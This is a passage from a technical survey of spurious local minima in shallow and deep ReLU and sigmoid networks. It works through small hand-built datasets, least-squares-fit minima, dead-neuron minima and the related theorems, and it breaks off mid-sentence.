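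At both minima, the first neuron slopes down on the left and the second slopes down on the right. At the global minimum, the constant $c=-1$ fits the point at $x=1$, where neither neuron is active, so the first neuron only has to fit the points at −1 and 0. At the spurious minimum, $c=-3$ fits the point at $x=10$, which the second neuron could have fitted, and the first neuron has to fit three points that do not lie on a line. Świrszcz and colleagues call an input where every neuron is inactive a blind spot, and note that the global minimum has one at $x=1$. They conclude that if the initial weights divide the inputs badly among the neurons, gradient descent may be unable to find the right division.

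A path along which the loss never rises still connects the spurious minimum to the global minimum. Raising $c$ and $b_2$ by $s$ while lowering $b_1$ by $s$ leaves all six outputs unchanged up to $s=4/3$, because the changes cancel. The first neuron's kink has then moved from $x=13/9$ to $x=1$. If all the weights now move in a straight line to the global minimum, the first neuron switches off at $x=1$ immediately and every error shrinks in the same proportion, so the loss falls steadily from 8/3 to zero.

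The spurious minimum is therefore part of a plateau with a downhill edge, like the one in the one-neuron, one-example loss. The loss never rises along this path, whereas it rises along every path out of the five-point minimum. Gradient descent still stops on the plateau.

The version with three neurons changes two desired outputs, to 3 at $x=-1$ and −6 at $x=12$, so that neither group lies on a line. Świrszcz and colleagues compare two local minima. In the worse one, one neuron covers the left-hand group and two cover the right-hand group, and the loss is 2/3. In the better one, two neurons cover the left-hand group and one covers the right-hand group, and the loss is 1/6. The proof is the same. A group with one active neuron gets its least-squares line, and a group with two gets an exact fit.

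Neither minimum is global, because the weights $w=(-3,1,1)$, $b=(1,-8,-11)$, $v=(1,-1,-1)$ and $c=-1$ give a loss of zero. Like the minimum with loss 2/3, this perfect fit has one neuron on the left and two on the right. That minimum therefore has the right number of neurons in each group, but its first neuron's kink is at $x=11/6$ when it should be between 0 and 1. As with two neurons, a path on which the loss never rises leads from each of these minima to zero loss.

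### Dead neurons

A third construction works for almost any dataset. If every neuron in a hidden layer of ReLUs is dead, the network's output is the constant $c$. Gradient descent then moves $c$ to the mean desired output $\bar y$ and leaves every other parameter unchanged.

Świrszcz and colleagues prove that such a point is a local minimum, and that it is spurious if the network has at least three neurons and the data meet a mild condition. They state the theorem for every setting in which the whole layer is dead, but it also needs $c=\bar y$, since otherwise a small change in $c$ lowers the loss. When $c=\bar y$, a small change of the weights leaves all the neurons dead, so the output stays constant, and no constant has a lower squared error than the mean.

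The condition on the data is that at some input, call it $x_r$, the average desired output $\nu$ differs from the overall mean. If all inputs are distinct, only a dataset with identical desired outputs fails it. Let $\mu$ be the average over the remaining examples. Choose a vector $u$ such that $u\cdot(x_i-x_r)$ is greater than 2 or less than −2 for every other input $x_i$. This is always possible for finitely many points: pick a direction in which none of them lines up with $x_r$, and make $u$ long enough. With $z=u\cdot(x-x_r)$, three neurons can form a narrow tent,

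$$T(z)=\max(0,z+1)-\max(0,2z)+\max(0,z-1),$$

which is 1 at $z=0$ and 0 wherever $|z|\ge 1$. The network $\mu+(\nu-\mu)\,T(z)$ returns $\nu$ at $x_r$ and $\mu$ at every other input. If $n$ of the $m$ examples are at $x_r$, its loss is lower than the loss of the dead network by

$$\frac{n(m-n)}{m}\,(\nu-\mu)^2 .$$

On the five-point dataset, a dead network has a loss of 21.2. A tent over $x=1$ has $\nu=-3$ and $\mu=1.5$, and it lowers the loss by 16.2 to 5. A tent over $x=-1$ lowers the loss only to 14, which is also the lowest loss a single neuron can reach. One neuron can single out an input at the edge of the data, so the full tent is necessary only for inputs surrounded by others.

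These minima differ from those in the previous examples in how easily a random start can reach them. The weights and biases for which the whole layer is dead fill a region of full dimension in parameter space, and gradient descent with a reasonable step size ends at the mean from any start in that region. On the five-point dataset, a neuron is dead if $5w+b<0$ and $-w+b<0$. If $w$ and $b$ are independent standard normal numbers, this happens about 16% of the time, so a layer of three neurons starts entirely dead in about 0.4% of runs. If the biases start at zero, no neuron starts dead on this dataset, because the inputs lie on both sides of zero. These figures leave out neurons that die during training.

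Updating the weights after each example let training escape from a saddle in the small XOR network, but it does not help here because a dead neuron's gradient is zero on every example. Adam, which rescales the steps using past gradients, also leaves a neuron's weights unchanged if the neuron has been dead from the start. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that inactive neurons stay frozen in this way, as part of its argument that stochastic gradient descent and Adam fail to reach global minimizers.

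A neuron can lead gradient descent to a poor local minimum even if it is inactive on only some of the examples. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves this for a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,w\cdot x)$, and two examples with positive desired outputs. The angle between the inputs is greater than 90°, with $-\|x_2\|^2<x_1\cdot x_2<0$. The initial weights are small, and the neuron starts slightly active on $x_2$ and slightly inactive on $x_1$. Gradient descent with a small enough step then converges to a local minimum that fits $x_2$ but not $x_1$.

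For example, suppose $x_1=(-0.5,\,1)$ and $x_2=(1,\,0)$ both have desired output 1. Only $x_2$ has a nonzero gradient, so each step moves $w$ in the direction of $x_2$. That raises $w\cdot x_2$ toward 1 and pushes $w\cdot x_1$ further below zero, to about −0.5. The network therefore outputs 0 on $x_1$ throughout training, although $w=(1,\,1.5)$ fits both examples. Two random inputs that are as likely to point one way as the other have a negative product half the time, so the condition on $x_1\cdot x_2$ is often met.

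Świrszcz and colleagues have a related construction for classification with the log loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. One outlier has positive coordinates, and all the other inputs have negative ones. If every weight starts positive and every bias at zero, only the outlier activates any neuron. Training then keeps increasing the weights to classify the outlier more confidently, while the other examples all continue to receive the same output, whatever their labels.

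The probability of such a start depends on the initialization. With $d$ inputs and $k$ neurons, $k(d+1)$ weights must all be positive. Two inputs and ten neurons give 30 weights. If each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the chance that all are positive is about one in a billion. Raising it to 99% requires a mean about 3.4 standard deviations above zero. The failure requires both a particular dataset and an unusual initialization, and Świrszcz and colleagues conclude that any proof of good behavior for finite networks must take at least one of them into account.

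*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli et al., 2026) classifies the local minima of ReLU networks by where the neurons' kinks lie relative to the training inputs. A neuron is out of bounds if all the inputs lie on one side of its kink. If they lie on the inactive side, the neuron is dead. If they lie on the active side, the neuron is linear on the data, and it can also be stuck if its output weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error. In an interior minimum, every neuron has inputs on both sides of its kink. The five-point and six-point minima are interior, and a dead layer is out of bounds.

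Sandbrink and colleagues analyzed the loss for one student neuron learning from one teacher neuron, with infinitely many Gaussian inputs and the output weight always at its best value. This loss has no spurious minima, because Gaussian inputs extend indefinitely, so the kink always has inputs on both sides. But if the student's initial direction is very different from the teacher's, its kink moves far outward before returning. In simulations on finite data, the kinks of such neurons moved outside the range of the data and stayed there.

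### Ten points for sigmoid neurons

All of these examples depend on the ReLU being exactly flat or exactly straight. A sigmoid is neither, so a sigmoid network needs a different construction. Świrszcz and colleagues give one with ten points, for a classification problem with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. For desired outputs of 0 and 1, cross-entropy is the sigmoid's matching loss, under which a single neuron has no spurious minima. The spurious minimum in this example must therefore come from the hidden layer.

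Świrszcz and colleagues found the dataset by a numerical search that applies gradient descent to the data points, rather than to the weights as in training, to create a minimum in the loss as a function of the weights. One can expect this to work because the data points have more coordinates than there are equations to satisfy. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the size used in the XOR literature, has nine weights, so a zero gradient amounts to nine equations. Ten points in the plane have twenty coordinates.

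A point with zero gradient can be a saddle, as in the XOR network, so Świrszcz and colleagues also checked the eigenvalues of the Hessian. This test can confirm a local minimum here because the weights of a sigmoid neuron, unlike those of a ReLU neuron, cannot be rescaled without changing the output.

The computed gradient is nearly zero but never exactly zero. The lemma that Sontag and Sussmann used for their binary example also implies that an exact local minimum lies close to the computed point if the remaining gradient is small enough compared with the curvature around that point.

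The loss at the spurious minimum is 0.5777 per example, only about 17% lower than the $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ of a network that returns 0.5 for every input. On a problem like this, there may be no finite weights that reach the lowest possible loss. Once a network puts every example on the correct side of 0.5, scaling up the parameters of its output neuron lowers the cross-entropy further, toward zero.

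Świrszcz and colleagues also squashed the XOR square into a four-point dataset on which training often stalls, but a stalled run does not prove that a local minimum exists, as the XOR dispute showed.

### How far a single dataset generalizes

The six-point dataset is a counterexample to the claim that every local minimum of a shallow ReLU network is global whenever the network can fit the data. A theorem of that kind therefore has to assume something about the data, the width, the activation or the initial weights.

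A counterexample does not show how common spurious local minima are. Yun and colleagues object that the ReLU datasets can be seen as isolated pathological cases because they imply nothing about generic data. Their own theorem covers nearly every dataset.

A short calculation partly answers the objection by showing that the spurious minimum in the five-point example doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the table. Treat the five desired outputs as a point in five-dimensional space. The square root of each loss is the distance from this point to a set of possible network outputs. The distance is 3.74 to the falling graphs, 4.24 to the rising graphs and 4.60 to the constants. If every desired output shifts by up to 0.08, the point moves by less than 0.18, so each distance changes by less than 0.18 and their order stays the same. The best rising graph is therefore still a spurious minimum.

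The same reasoning applies to a one-neuron network with one input and any number of examples with distinct inputs. Suppose the labels at the smallest and largest inputs are both above the mean. A graph that is flat except for a rise at the last point has a lower loss than any constant, and so does one that is flat except for a rise at the first point. Each of these two families of graphs contains a local minimum, and any continuous path between the families passes through a constant. Unless the lowest losses in the two families are equal, the higher one belongs to a spurious minimum. Both end labels are above the mean in about a quarter of all datasets with many random, independent labels.

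The networks' small width is a more serious limitation. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* lists the datasets of Świrszcz and colleagues as examples with two or three neurons and fixed inputs, and argues that such examples are relatively easy to construct. Favorable theorems about large networks usually assume smooth activations, generic inputs and at least as many neurons as examples, and a counterexample must satisfy the same assumptions to contradict them. The six-point dataset does not meet the last assumption because it has three times as many examples as neurons. The theorem about dead neurons holds for any width of at least three, but if neurons start dead independently, the chance that all of them start dead shrinks exponentially with width.

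Very small datasets can also make results look too optimistic. The same work proves that with two examples, one-dimensional input and two hidden neurons, every local minimum is global for a class of smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing activations that are nonzero at zero. The researchers first conjectured that wide networks would have no spurious local minima on larger datasets either. Their attempt to extend the proof failed at three examples and three neurons, which led them to a counterexample.

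## Local minima at the least-squares fit for almost every dataset

A ReLU layer in which every neuron is dead gives a spurious local minimum for almost any dataset. The opposite arrangement usually gives a lower loss, but one that is still not the lowest. When every neuron is active on every example, the network computes a linear function plus a constant on the data, and it still does so after any small change of the weights. The best such output is the least-squares fit, the result of ordinary linear regression. Yun and colleagues proved that this fit gives a spurious local minimum under four mild conditions:

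- The network has one output, and no linear function plus a constant fits the data exactly.
- All the inputs are distinct.
- The activation is $s_+z$ for positive $z$ and $s_-z$ for negative $z$, with $s_+>0$, $s_-\ge 0$ and $s_+\ne s_-$. The ReLU has $s_+=1$ and $s_-=0$, and a "leaky" ReLU has a small positive $s_-$.
- The hidden layer has at least two neurons.

The training loss, half the sum of squared errors, then has infinitely many spurious local minima, all with the same loss as the least-squares fit.

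Nearly all real datasets meet the first condition. With $d$ input coordinates, a linear function plus a constant can match any labels on $d+1$ points in general position, but with $d+2$ or more points it fails for almost all labels. The second condition matters because no function can fit two different labels at the same input. If the data are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the least-squares line passes through the average label at each input, so no network can achieve a lower squared loss. The theorem sets no upper limit on the width, so it also covers networks with more neurons than examples, unlike the results for the hand-built ReLU datasets.

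### Why the least-squares fit is a local minimum

Take the three examples $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ and a network with two ReLU neurons,

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x+b_1)+v_2\max(0,w_2x+b_2)+c .$$

The least-squares line is $\bar y(x)=\tfrac12x-\tfrac16$. Some of its values are negative, and a ReLU would set them to zero. The proof therefore raises the line until it is positive on all the data, passes it through the first neuron unchanged, and lowers it again with the constant $c$. Raising it by 1 is enough here, which gives $w_1=\tfrac12$, $b_1=\tfrac56$, $v_1=1$ and $c=-1$. The second neuron has $w_2=0$, $b_2=1$ and $v_2=0$, so it is active on every example but contributes nothing to the output.

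| $x$ | desired output | network output | error $r$ | input to neuron 1 | input to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 11/6 | 1 |

The loss is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{36}+\tfrac4{36}+\tfrac1{36}\right)=\tfrac1{12}$.

Now change all seven parameters slightly. Every neuron's input stays positive, so the network still computes a linear function plus a constant on the data. Its output on example $i$ changes by $\Delta\cdot x_i+\delta$ for some $\Delta$ and $\delta$, and the new loss is

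$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(r_i+\Delta\cdot x_i+\delta\big)^2=\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2+\sum_i r_i\,(\Delta\cdot x_i+\delta)+\tfrac12\sum_i(\Delta\cdot x_i+\delta)^2 .$$

The middle sum is zero for every $\Delta$ and $\delta$ because the errors of a least-squares fit add up to zero, and so do their products with each input coordinate. Otherwise a small shift or tilt would improve the fit. In the example, $-\tfrac16+\tfrac13-\tfrac16=0$ and $0\cdot(-\tfrac16)+1\cdot\tfrac13+2\cdot(-\tfrac16)=0$. The last sum cannot be negative, so no small change lowers the loss.

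### How far the weights can move

The argument requires only that every neuron's input stay positive on every example. In the three-point dataset, this holds if the inputs are positive at the two end points, meaning $b_j>0$ and $2w_j+b_j>0$ for both neurons. These conditions hold if each of $w_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ changes by less than $\tfrac13$. The limit can't be larger, because the second neuron's input at $x=2$ reaches zero when $w_2=-\tfrac13$ and $b_2=\tfrac23$. The output weights and the constant $c$ can change by any amount. The loss is therefore at least $\tfrac1{12}$ throughout an unbounded region of weight space, and Yun and colleagues point out that every local minimum in such a region is spurious.

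One number explains what happens outside the region. Let $D=f(0)-2f(1)+f(2)$, which measures how sharply the outputs bend upward. A straight line has $D=0$ and the desired outputs have $D=1$. The lowest loss compatible with a given bend is

$$\frac{(1-D)^2}{12}.$$

If the second neuron switches off at $x=2$ but stays active at 0 and 1, and the first neuron is still active everywhere, then $D=v_2\,|2w_2+b_2|$. Any positive $v_2$ then bends the output in the right direction. Since $v_2=0$ at the minimum, one can escape by moving $w_2$ and $b_2$ past the limit, which doesn't change the loss, and then raising $v_2$, which lowers it.

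### Finding a lower loss

The second half of the proof has to show, for any dataset that meets the conditions, that some weights do better than the least-squares fit. Yun and colleagues sort the examples by their least-squares values $\bar y_i$ and choose a threshold $\beta$ halfway between two neighboring values that differ. One neuron handles the examples above the threshold and another handles those below it. For the ReLU, the network is

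$$f(x)=\beta+\max\big(0,\bar y(x)-\beta+\gamma\big)-\max\big(0,\beta-\bar y(x)+\gamma\big).$$

If $\gamma$ is small compared with the gap between the two groups, the output is $\bar y_i+\gamma$ for every example above the threshold and $\bar y_i-\gamma$ for every example below it. A positive $\gamma$ pushes the groups apart and a negative one pulls them together. Let $S$ be the sum of the errors below the threshold. The errors above it then add up to $-S$, and with $m$ examples the loss changes by

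$$-2S\gamma+\tfrac m2\gamma^2 .$$

Whenever $S$ is not zero, a small $\gamma$ with the same sign as $S$ lowers the loss. If the gap allows it, the best value is $\gamma=2S/m$, which lowers the loss by $2S^2/m$.

In the example, the threshold between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ is $\beta=\tfrac1{12}$. Only the first example lies below it, so $S=-\tfrac16$ and the best push is $\gamma=-\tfrac19$. The outputs become $-\tfrac1{18}$, $\tfrac29$ and $\tfrac{13}{18}$, and the loss falls from $\tfrac9{108}$ to $\tfrac7{108}$. This decrease proves that the minimum is spurious, but the loss can fall much further. The function $\max(0,x-1)$, which needs only one neuron, returns 0, 0 and 1 and has zero loss.

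For some datasets, such as $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the least-squares line is flat, so all its values are equal and no threshold can separate them. Yun and colleagues treat such cases with a longer perturbation argument. With a single input coordinate, a flat line is the only difficulty. If the line sloped and the errors below every threshold summed to zero, each error would be zero and the line would fit the data exactly.

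The same proof covers activations that are almost linear. With $s_-=1$ and $s_+=1+\varepsilon$, the activation can be written $\sigma(z)=z+\varepsilon\max(0,z)$. The push shrinks by the factor $\varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon)$, so the improvement that it guarantees shrinks too. But the lowest loss on the three points does not rise, because

$$\frac{\sigma(x-1)}{\varepsilon}-\frac{\sigma(x+1)}{\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon)}+\frac2\varepsilon=\max(0,x-1)$$

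at all three inputs. For every positive $\varepsilon$, the network has a local minimum with loss $\tfrac1{12}$ and a global minimum with loss zero. At $\varepsilon=0$ the network is linear and $\tfrac1{12}$ is the lowest loss it can reach. A slight nonlinearity therefore turns a global minimum into a spurious one at once, although the weights of the perfect fit grow like $1/\varepsilon$.

### Infinitely many flat minima

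Yun and colleagues obtain infinitely many local minima by rescaling the first neuron by a factor $t>0$, since each $t$ gives a different one with the same loss.

Rescaling accounts for only a small part of this set. While both neurons are active on every example, the output depends on the seven parameters only through its slope and intercept. The network computes the least-squares line whenever

$$v_1w_1+v_2w_2=\tfrac12,\qquad v_1b_1+v_2b_2+c=-\tfrac16 .$$

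Two equations in seven unknowns leave a five-dimensional set of local minima. The loss is constant on this set, so none of these minima is strict. The theorem is therefore compatible with an earlier result that the loss has no spurious valleys, and hence no strict spurious minima, when the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

The minimum persists under small changes in the data, even though it is flat. The new data have a slightly different least-squares line, and the theorem applies to them as well. The minimum could disappear only if the change put all the points on a line, which no small change does.

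### Deeper networks, other losses and several outputs

He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, extended the theorem to networks with any number of layers, several outputs and any piecewise linear activation. Their proof covers all continuously differentiable losses whose derivative is zero only at a perfect prediction. Every hidden layer must be wider than the output layer, and the activation must have a kink where the slopes on the two sides do not sum to zero. This last condition excludes $a|z|$, but is unnecessary if the layers are slightly wider.

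The construction again keeps each neuron on one straight piece of its activation function. In a deep network, He and colleagues choose each layer's biases so that the next layer's inputs also stay on a single piece. If the piece has finite length, they first shrink and shift the inputs to fit inside it. For a general loss, the errors of the best linear fit have no formula, so they replace the push by $\gamma$ with a Taylor expansion, which shows that some change to the weights lowers the loss.

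He and colleagues also describe the minima in a shallow network with two-piece activations. They divide weight space into cells, regions in which the set of neurons active on each example is fixed. Within a cell, the output on each example is linear in the products $v_jw_j$ and $v_jb_j$, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in these products. They prove that every local minimum inside a cell attains the lowest loss in that cell, and that for a strictly convex loss these minima form one connected valley. An earlier proof for squared error had not ruled out a lower point near the edge of the cell.

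The three-point dataset shows what this means in practice:

| Cell | Best outputs at $x=0,1,2$ | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons dead | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both neurons active on every example | −1/6, 1/3, 5/6 | 1/12 |
| One neuron active on every example, the other only at $x=2$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Each row is a local minimum, and the first two are spurious. A cell can have no local minimum in its interior, because its loss may keep falling toward the edge. The result does not show how the lowest losses of different cells compare, which determines whether a local minimum is spurious.

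### Any activation with a straight segment

*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) removed the requirement that the activation consist entirely of straight pieces. The activation only has to be continuous, contain one straight segment of any length, and not be a polynomial. The exponential linear unit, which equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ for negative $z$, meets these conditions, but the sigmoid does not.

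To obtain a local minimum, the construction keeps the neuron's inputs within the activation function's straight segment. For example, the function that clips $z$ to $[-1,1]$ is straight between those limits. On the three-point dataset, one such neuron with $w=\tfrac16$ and $b=0$ receives the inputs 0, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. With output weight 3 and constant $-\tfrac16$, the network reproduces the least-squares line. A short segment therefore requires small hidden weights and a large output weight, whereas the ReLU construction uses large biases.

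The harder part is to prove that this minimum is spurious without knowing the exact shape of the activation. Christof and Kowalczyk do so by contradiction, using the universal approximation theorem. This theorem guarantees that, for any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, a weighted sum of enough neurons comes as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded set. For squared error and a shallow network, the argument runs as follows:

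1. Suppose that no setting of the network has a lower loss than the least-squares fit $\bar y$.
2. Use one neuron to compute $\bar y$, and another to add a small multiple $s$ of some function $g(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. The loss changes by $s\sum_i r_i\,g(x_i)$ plus a term of order $s^2$.
3. Since $s$ can be positive or negative, the sum $\sum_i r_i\,g(x_i)$ must be zero for every choice of $w$ and $b$.
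4. It must then be zero for every weighted sum of neurons as well, and by the approximation theorem for every continuous function in place of $g$.
5. A continuous function that is close to 1 at one example and 0 at all the others picks out that example's error. Every error is therefore zero, which contradicts the assumption that no linear function fits the data.

The approximation theorem concerns networks of unlimited width, but the argument can apply it to a network with only two neurons because the condition in step 3 involves a single neuron at a time and carries over to sums of neurons. On the three points, $g(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ gives $\sum_i r_i\,g(x_i)=-\tfrac16$. Adding one sixth of this neuron to the least-squares line lowers the loss from $\tfrac6{72}$ to $\tfrac5{72}$.

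This more general proof does not give explicit weights or an estimate of how much lower the loss can go. The push by $\gamma$ gives both, but only for activations with two linear pieces.

Christof and Kowalczyk also show that, for a network with $M$ parameters and $d$ inputs, the set of spurious minima has dimension at least $M-d-1$. The three-point network has seven parameters and one input, so the bound is five, which matches the dimension found by counting equations. If the activation has a constant segment, as the ReLU does, a second theorem shows that there are spurious minima at the best constant output and that they form a set of dimension at least $M-1$. This extends the result of Świrszcz and colleagues on dead layers, which used a tent function built from three neurons. One neuron is enough, because some neuron always correlates with the errors of the best constant.

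Christof and Kowalczyk's theorems also apply to infinitely many inputs, as long as these fill a closed and bounded region. The same minima therefore appear in many population losses, and also in the test error, since the proof doesn't depend on whether the loss is used for training or testing. The ReLU construction needs bounded inputs, because no ReLU neuron with nonzero $w$ is active on all Gaussian inputs. They expect the theorems to extend to unbounded inputs for well-behaved activations and losses, but do not prove this.

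### Minima that fit groups of examples

A network at any of these minima applies a single linear function to the whole dataset. Liu (2021), in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common for Deep Neural Networks*, objected that such points lie in unimportant regions of weight space, which training from a sensible initialization usually does not visit. Liu constructed minima at which a ReLU network fits different groups of examples with different linear pieces, so some neurons can be inactive.

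Liu's motivating example has 40 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with desired output $x^2$. Divide them into neighboring groups of equal size and give each group its own least-squares line. The mean squared error can be calculated exactly:

| Number of groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | 0.00037 |

A shallow network with four ReLU neurons can produce each of the three fits. The lines of neighboring groups meet in the gap between the groups, so every kink lies between two examples. As in the six-point dataset of Świrszcz and colleagues, each group has its best line, so all three fits are local minima, the first two of them spurious.

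Liu's general theorem covers any continuous loss and any data that no linear function fits. It requires two hidden layers, each with two neurons per output. The first layer computes the linear pieces, and the later layers join them by taking maxima and minima. If neighboring pieces do not meet in the gap between the groups of examples they cover, extra pieces that cover no examples connect them. Liu also extends the construction to convolutional networks.

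The theorem guarantees less than the example suggests. For networks of the minimum size, Liu's proof compares one linear piece with two, so the spurious minimum it guarantees is again the linear fit. A minimum with more than one piece is spurious only if the network can represent a finer grouping that lowers the loss. Liu states that this depends on the data and the current grouping. Larger networks can represent more groupings and so have more of these minima, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often training reaches one.

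### Poor fits and unusual weights

The loss at a spurious minimum at the linear fit can be far above the global minimum. Multiplying the desired outputs of the three-point dataset by 100 multiplies the spurious loss by 10,000, to about 833, while the global minimum stays at zero. Christof (2020) proved in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* that, for squared error, such minima can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best solution, in both absolute and relative terms.

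Penalizing large weights does not always remove spurious minima. Christof showed that, under suitable assumptions on the network and the penalty, spurious minima still exist for an open set of combinations of labels and penalty strengths. But an open set can be small, so the theorem does not show that a typical penalty fails on ordinary data.

The objection about unusual weights is stronger. Suppose that $w$ and $b$ are independent standard normal numbers. A neuron is then active on all three example inputs with probability about 0.32, and all ten neurons are in about one initialization in 80,000. But not all ten need to be active, because a dead neuron does not bend the output either. The best output is still the least-squares line if each neuron is either dead or active on every example and at least one is active. Ten neurons start this way about 1.3% of the time, although their kinks may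 move into the data during training. Starting the biases at zero prevents both states if the inputs surround the origin.

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues proved that a deep ReLU network inherits the local minima of a linear model. They then trained such networks from unusual starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network started at weights that reproduce a trained linear classifier, and others started with large biases.

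| Start | Loss at the start | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Weights that reproduce the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Biases drawn between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Biases drawn between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

The network that started at the linear classifier stayed there, and all its neurons remained active on every training image. The linear classifier classified only 40.5% of the test images correctly, so stopping at a linear fit gives poor results on real photographs. The two runs with the largest biases ended with an even higher loss, close to $\ln 10\approx2.30$, the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability, so they must have stopped somewhere other than the linear fit. The gradients in these runs were small but not zero, which is not enough to prove that training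 reached a local minimum. For moderate biases, Goldblum and colleagues got a poor result only when they turned off momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

They also found that the minimum at the linear classifier was very sharp, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 114,000, compared with 24 after a default start. A minimum can be flat in some directions and steep in others, and rescaling a neuron changes how steep it is. In the three-point example, multiplying $w_1$ and $b_1$ by $t$ makes the curvature along $v_1$ equal to $\tfrac{35}6t^2$. At $t=10$, gradient descent with a step size larger than about 0.0034 moves away from the minimum, even though the network computes the same function as at $t=1$.

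Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks avoid bad minima because practitioners have refined initializations and optimizers. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) offers a complementary explanation. It proves that, for generic inputs, most activation patterns of mildly overparameterized ReLU networks correspond to regions without bad local minima, whether one counts the patterns or measures their volume. The all-active region would then be one of the exceptions. Training can still end near the least-squares fit without unusual starting weights. Under a restricted data model, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves that gradient flow from small random weights does so when there are enough examples, whatever the width.

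## Local minima with smooth activation functions

In the proofs that construct a local minimum at the linear least-squares fit, every neuron stays on a linear piece of its activation, so all nearby networks are linear on the data. This argument does not carry over to sigmoid and tanh, which have no linear piece. With these activations, a small change in a hidden weight makes the network's output slightly nonlinear, which can fit the data better than the linear fit does.

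### Why curvature breaks the linear argument

Take a single input coordinate and a neuron with hidden weight 0, bias $b$ and output weight $v$, which outputs $v\sigma(b)$ on every example. If the hidden weight changes to a small number $\delta$, the output becomes

$$v\sigma(b+\delta x)=v\sigma(b)+v\sigma'(b)\,\delta x+\tfrac12 v\sigma''(b)\,\delta^2x^2+\dots$$

Let $r_i$ be the error on example $i$ (output minus label) and $t_i$ the change in the output. Half the sum of squared errors then changes by

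$$\sum_i r_it_i+\tfrac12\sum_i t_i^2 .$$

At a least-squares fit, the first sum is again zero for a linear neuron. For a curved neuron, the term $\tfrac12 v\sigma''(b)\,\delta^2\sum_i r_ix_i^2$ remains, and it is of the same order in $\delta$ as the second sum. This term is negative if the neuron's curvature moves the predictions toward the labels. If it is also large enough to outweigh the second sum, the least-squares fit is a saddle.

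A proof for smooth activations therefore has to show that the neurons bend away from the labels, or that any decrease in loss from bending toward them is outweighed by an increase. It also has to check higher-order terms in directions where all the second-order terms are zero. For example, $x^2-y^4$ has no downward curvature at the origin but decreases along the $y$-axis.

### Three examples and two neurons

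Yun and colleagues used a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, trained on three examples. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have label 0, and their midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has label 1. A linear function plus a constant cannot fit all three labels, because its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the other two inputs. The least-squares fit of this form is the constant $\tfrac13$, which has errors $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac23$. Half the sum of the squared errors is $\tfrac13$.

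To reproduce this constant, they set both hidden weights of neuron $j$ to $a_j$ and all biases to zero. The two coordinates of every input add to 1, so neuron $j$ receives $a_j$ on all three examples. The output weights satisfy $v_1\sigma(a_1)+v_2\sigma(a_2)=\tfrac13$.

Now change all nine parameters slightly. Let $A$, $B$ and $M$ be the changes in the output at $(1,0)$, at $(0,1)$ and at the midpoint. The loss becomes

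$$\tfrac13+\tfrac13\,(A+B-2M)+\tfrac12\,(A^2+B^2+M^2).$$

With linear neurons, $A+B-2M$ would be zero. With curved neurons it depends on $D_j$, the difference between the two hidden weights of neuron $j$ after the change, which measures how far the neuron has tilted. To leading order, the loss is

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac32M^2+\tfrac1{12}\big(v_1\sigma''(a_1)D_1^2+v_2\sigma''(a_2)D_2^2\big)+\tfrac14\big(v_1\sigma'(a_1)D_1+v_2\sigma'(a_2)D_2\big)^2 .$$

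Only three quantities, $M$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, appear here, so six of the nine directions are flat. Yun and colleagues handle these with an algebraic identity: for every $n\ge2$, the expression

$$a^n+b^n-2\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)^n$$

has the factor $(a-b)^2$. A similar identity covers products of the two neurons' terms. All the remaining higher-order terms therefore contain $D_1^2$, $D_2^2$ or $D_1D_2$, multiplied by something that shrinks to zero with the perturbation, so for small changes they cannot outweigh the terms above. If $D_1=D_2=0$, each neuron still receives one number on all three examples. The output is then constant, and no constant does better than $\tfrac13$.

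The theorem asks three things of the activation:

- Two neurons can produce the output $\tfrac13$ at some points $a_1$ and $a_2$, near which the activation equals its Taylor series.
- At those points, the terms in $D_1$ and $D_2$ add up to a positive number unless both are zero.
- Two neurons can have outputs in the same ratio at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but in a different ratio at the midpoint. A weighted difference of the two is then zero at the first two inputs and can equal 1 at the third, which gives zero loss.

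The sigmoid meets the first two conditions with $a_1=a_2=-\ln3\approx-1.10$ and $v_1=v_2=\tfrac23$. There $\sigma=\tfrac14$, $\sigma'=\tfrac3{16}$ and $\sigma''=\tfrac3{32}$, so the output is $2\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac13$ and the terms in $D_1$ and $D_2$ are

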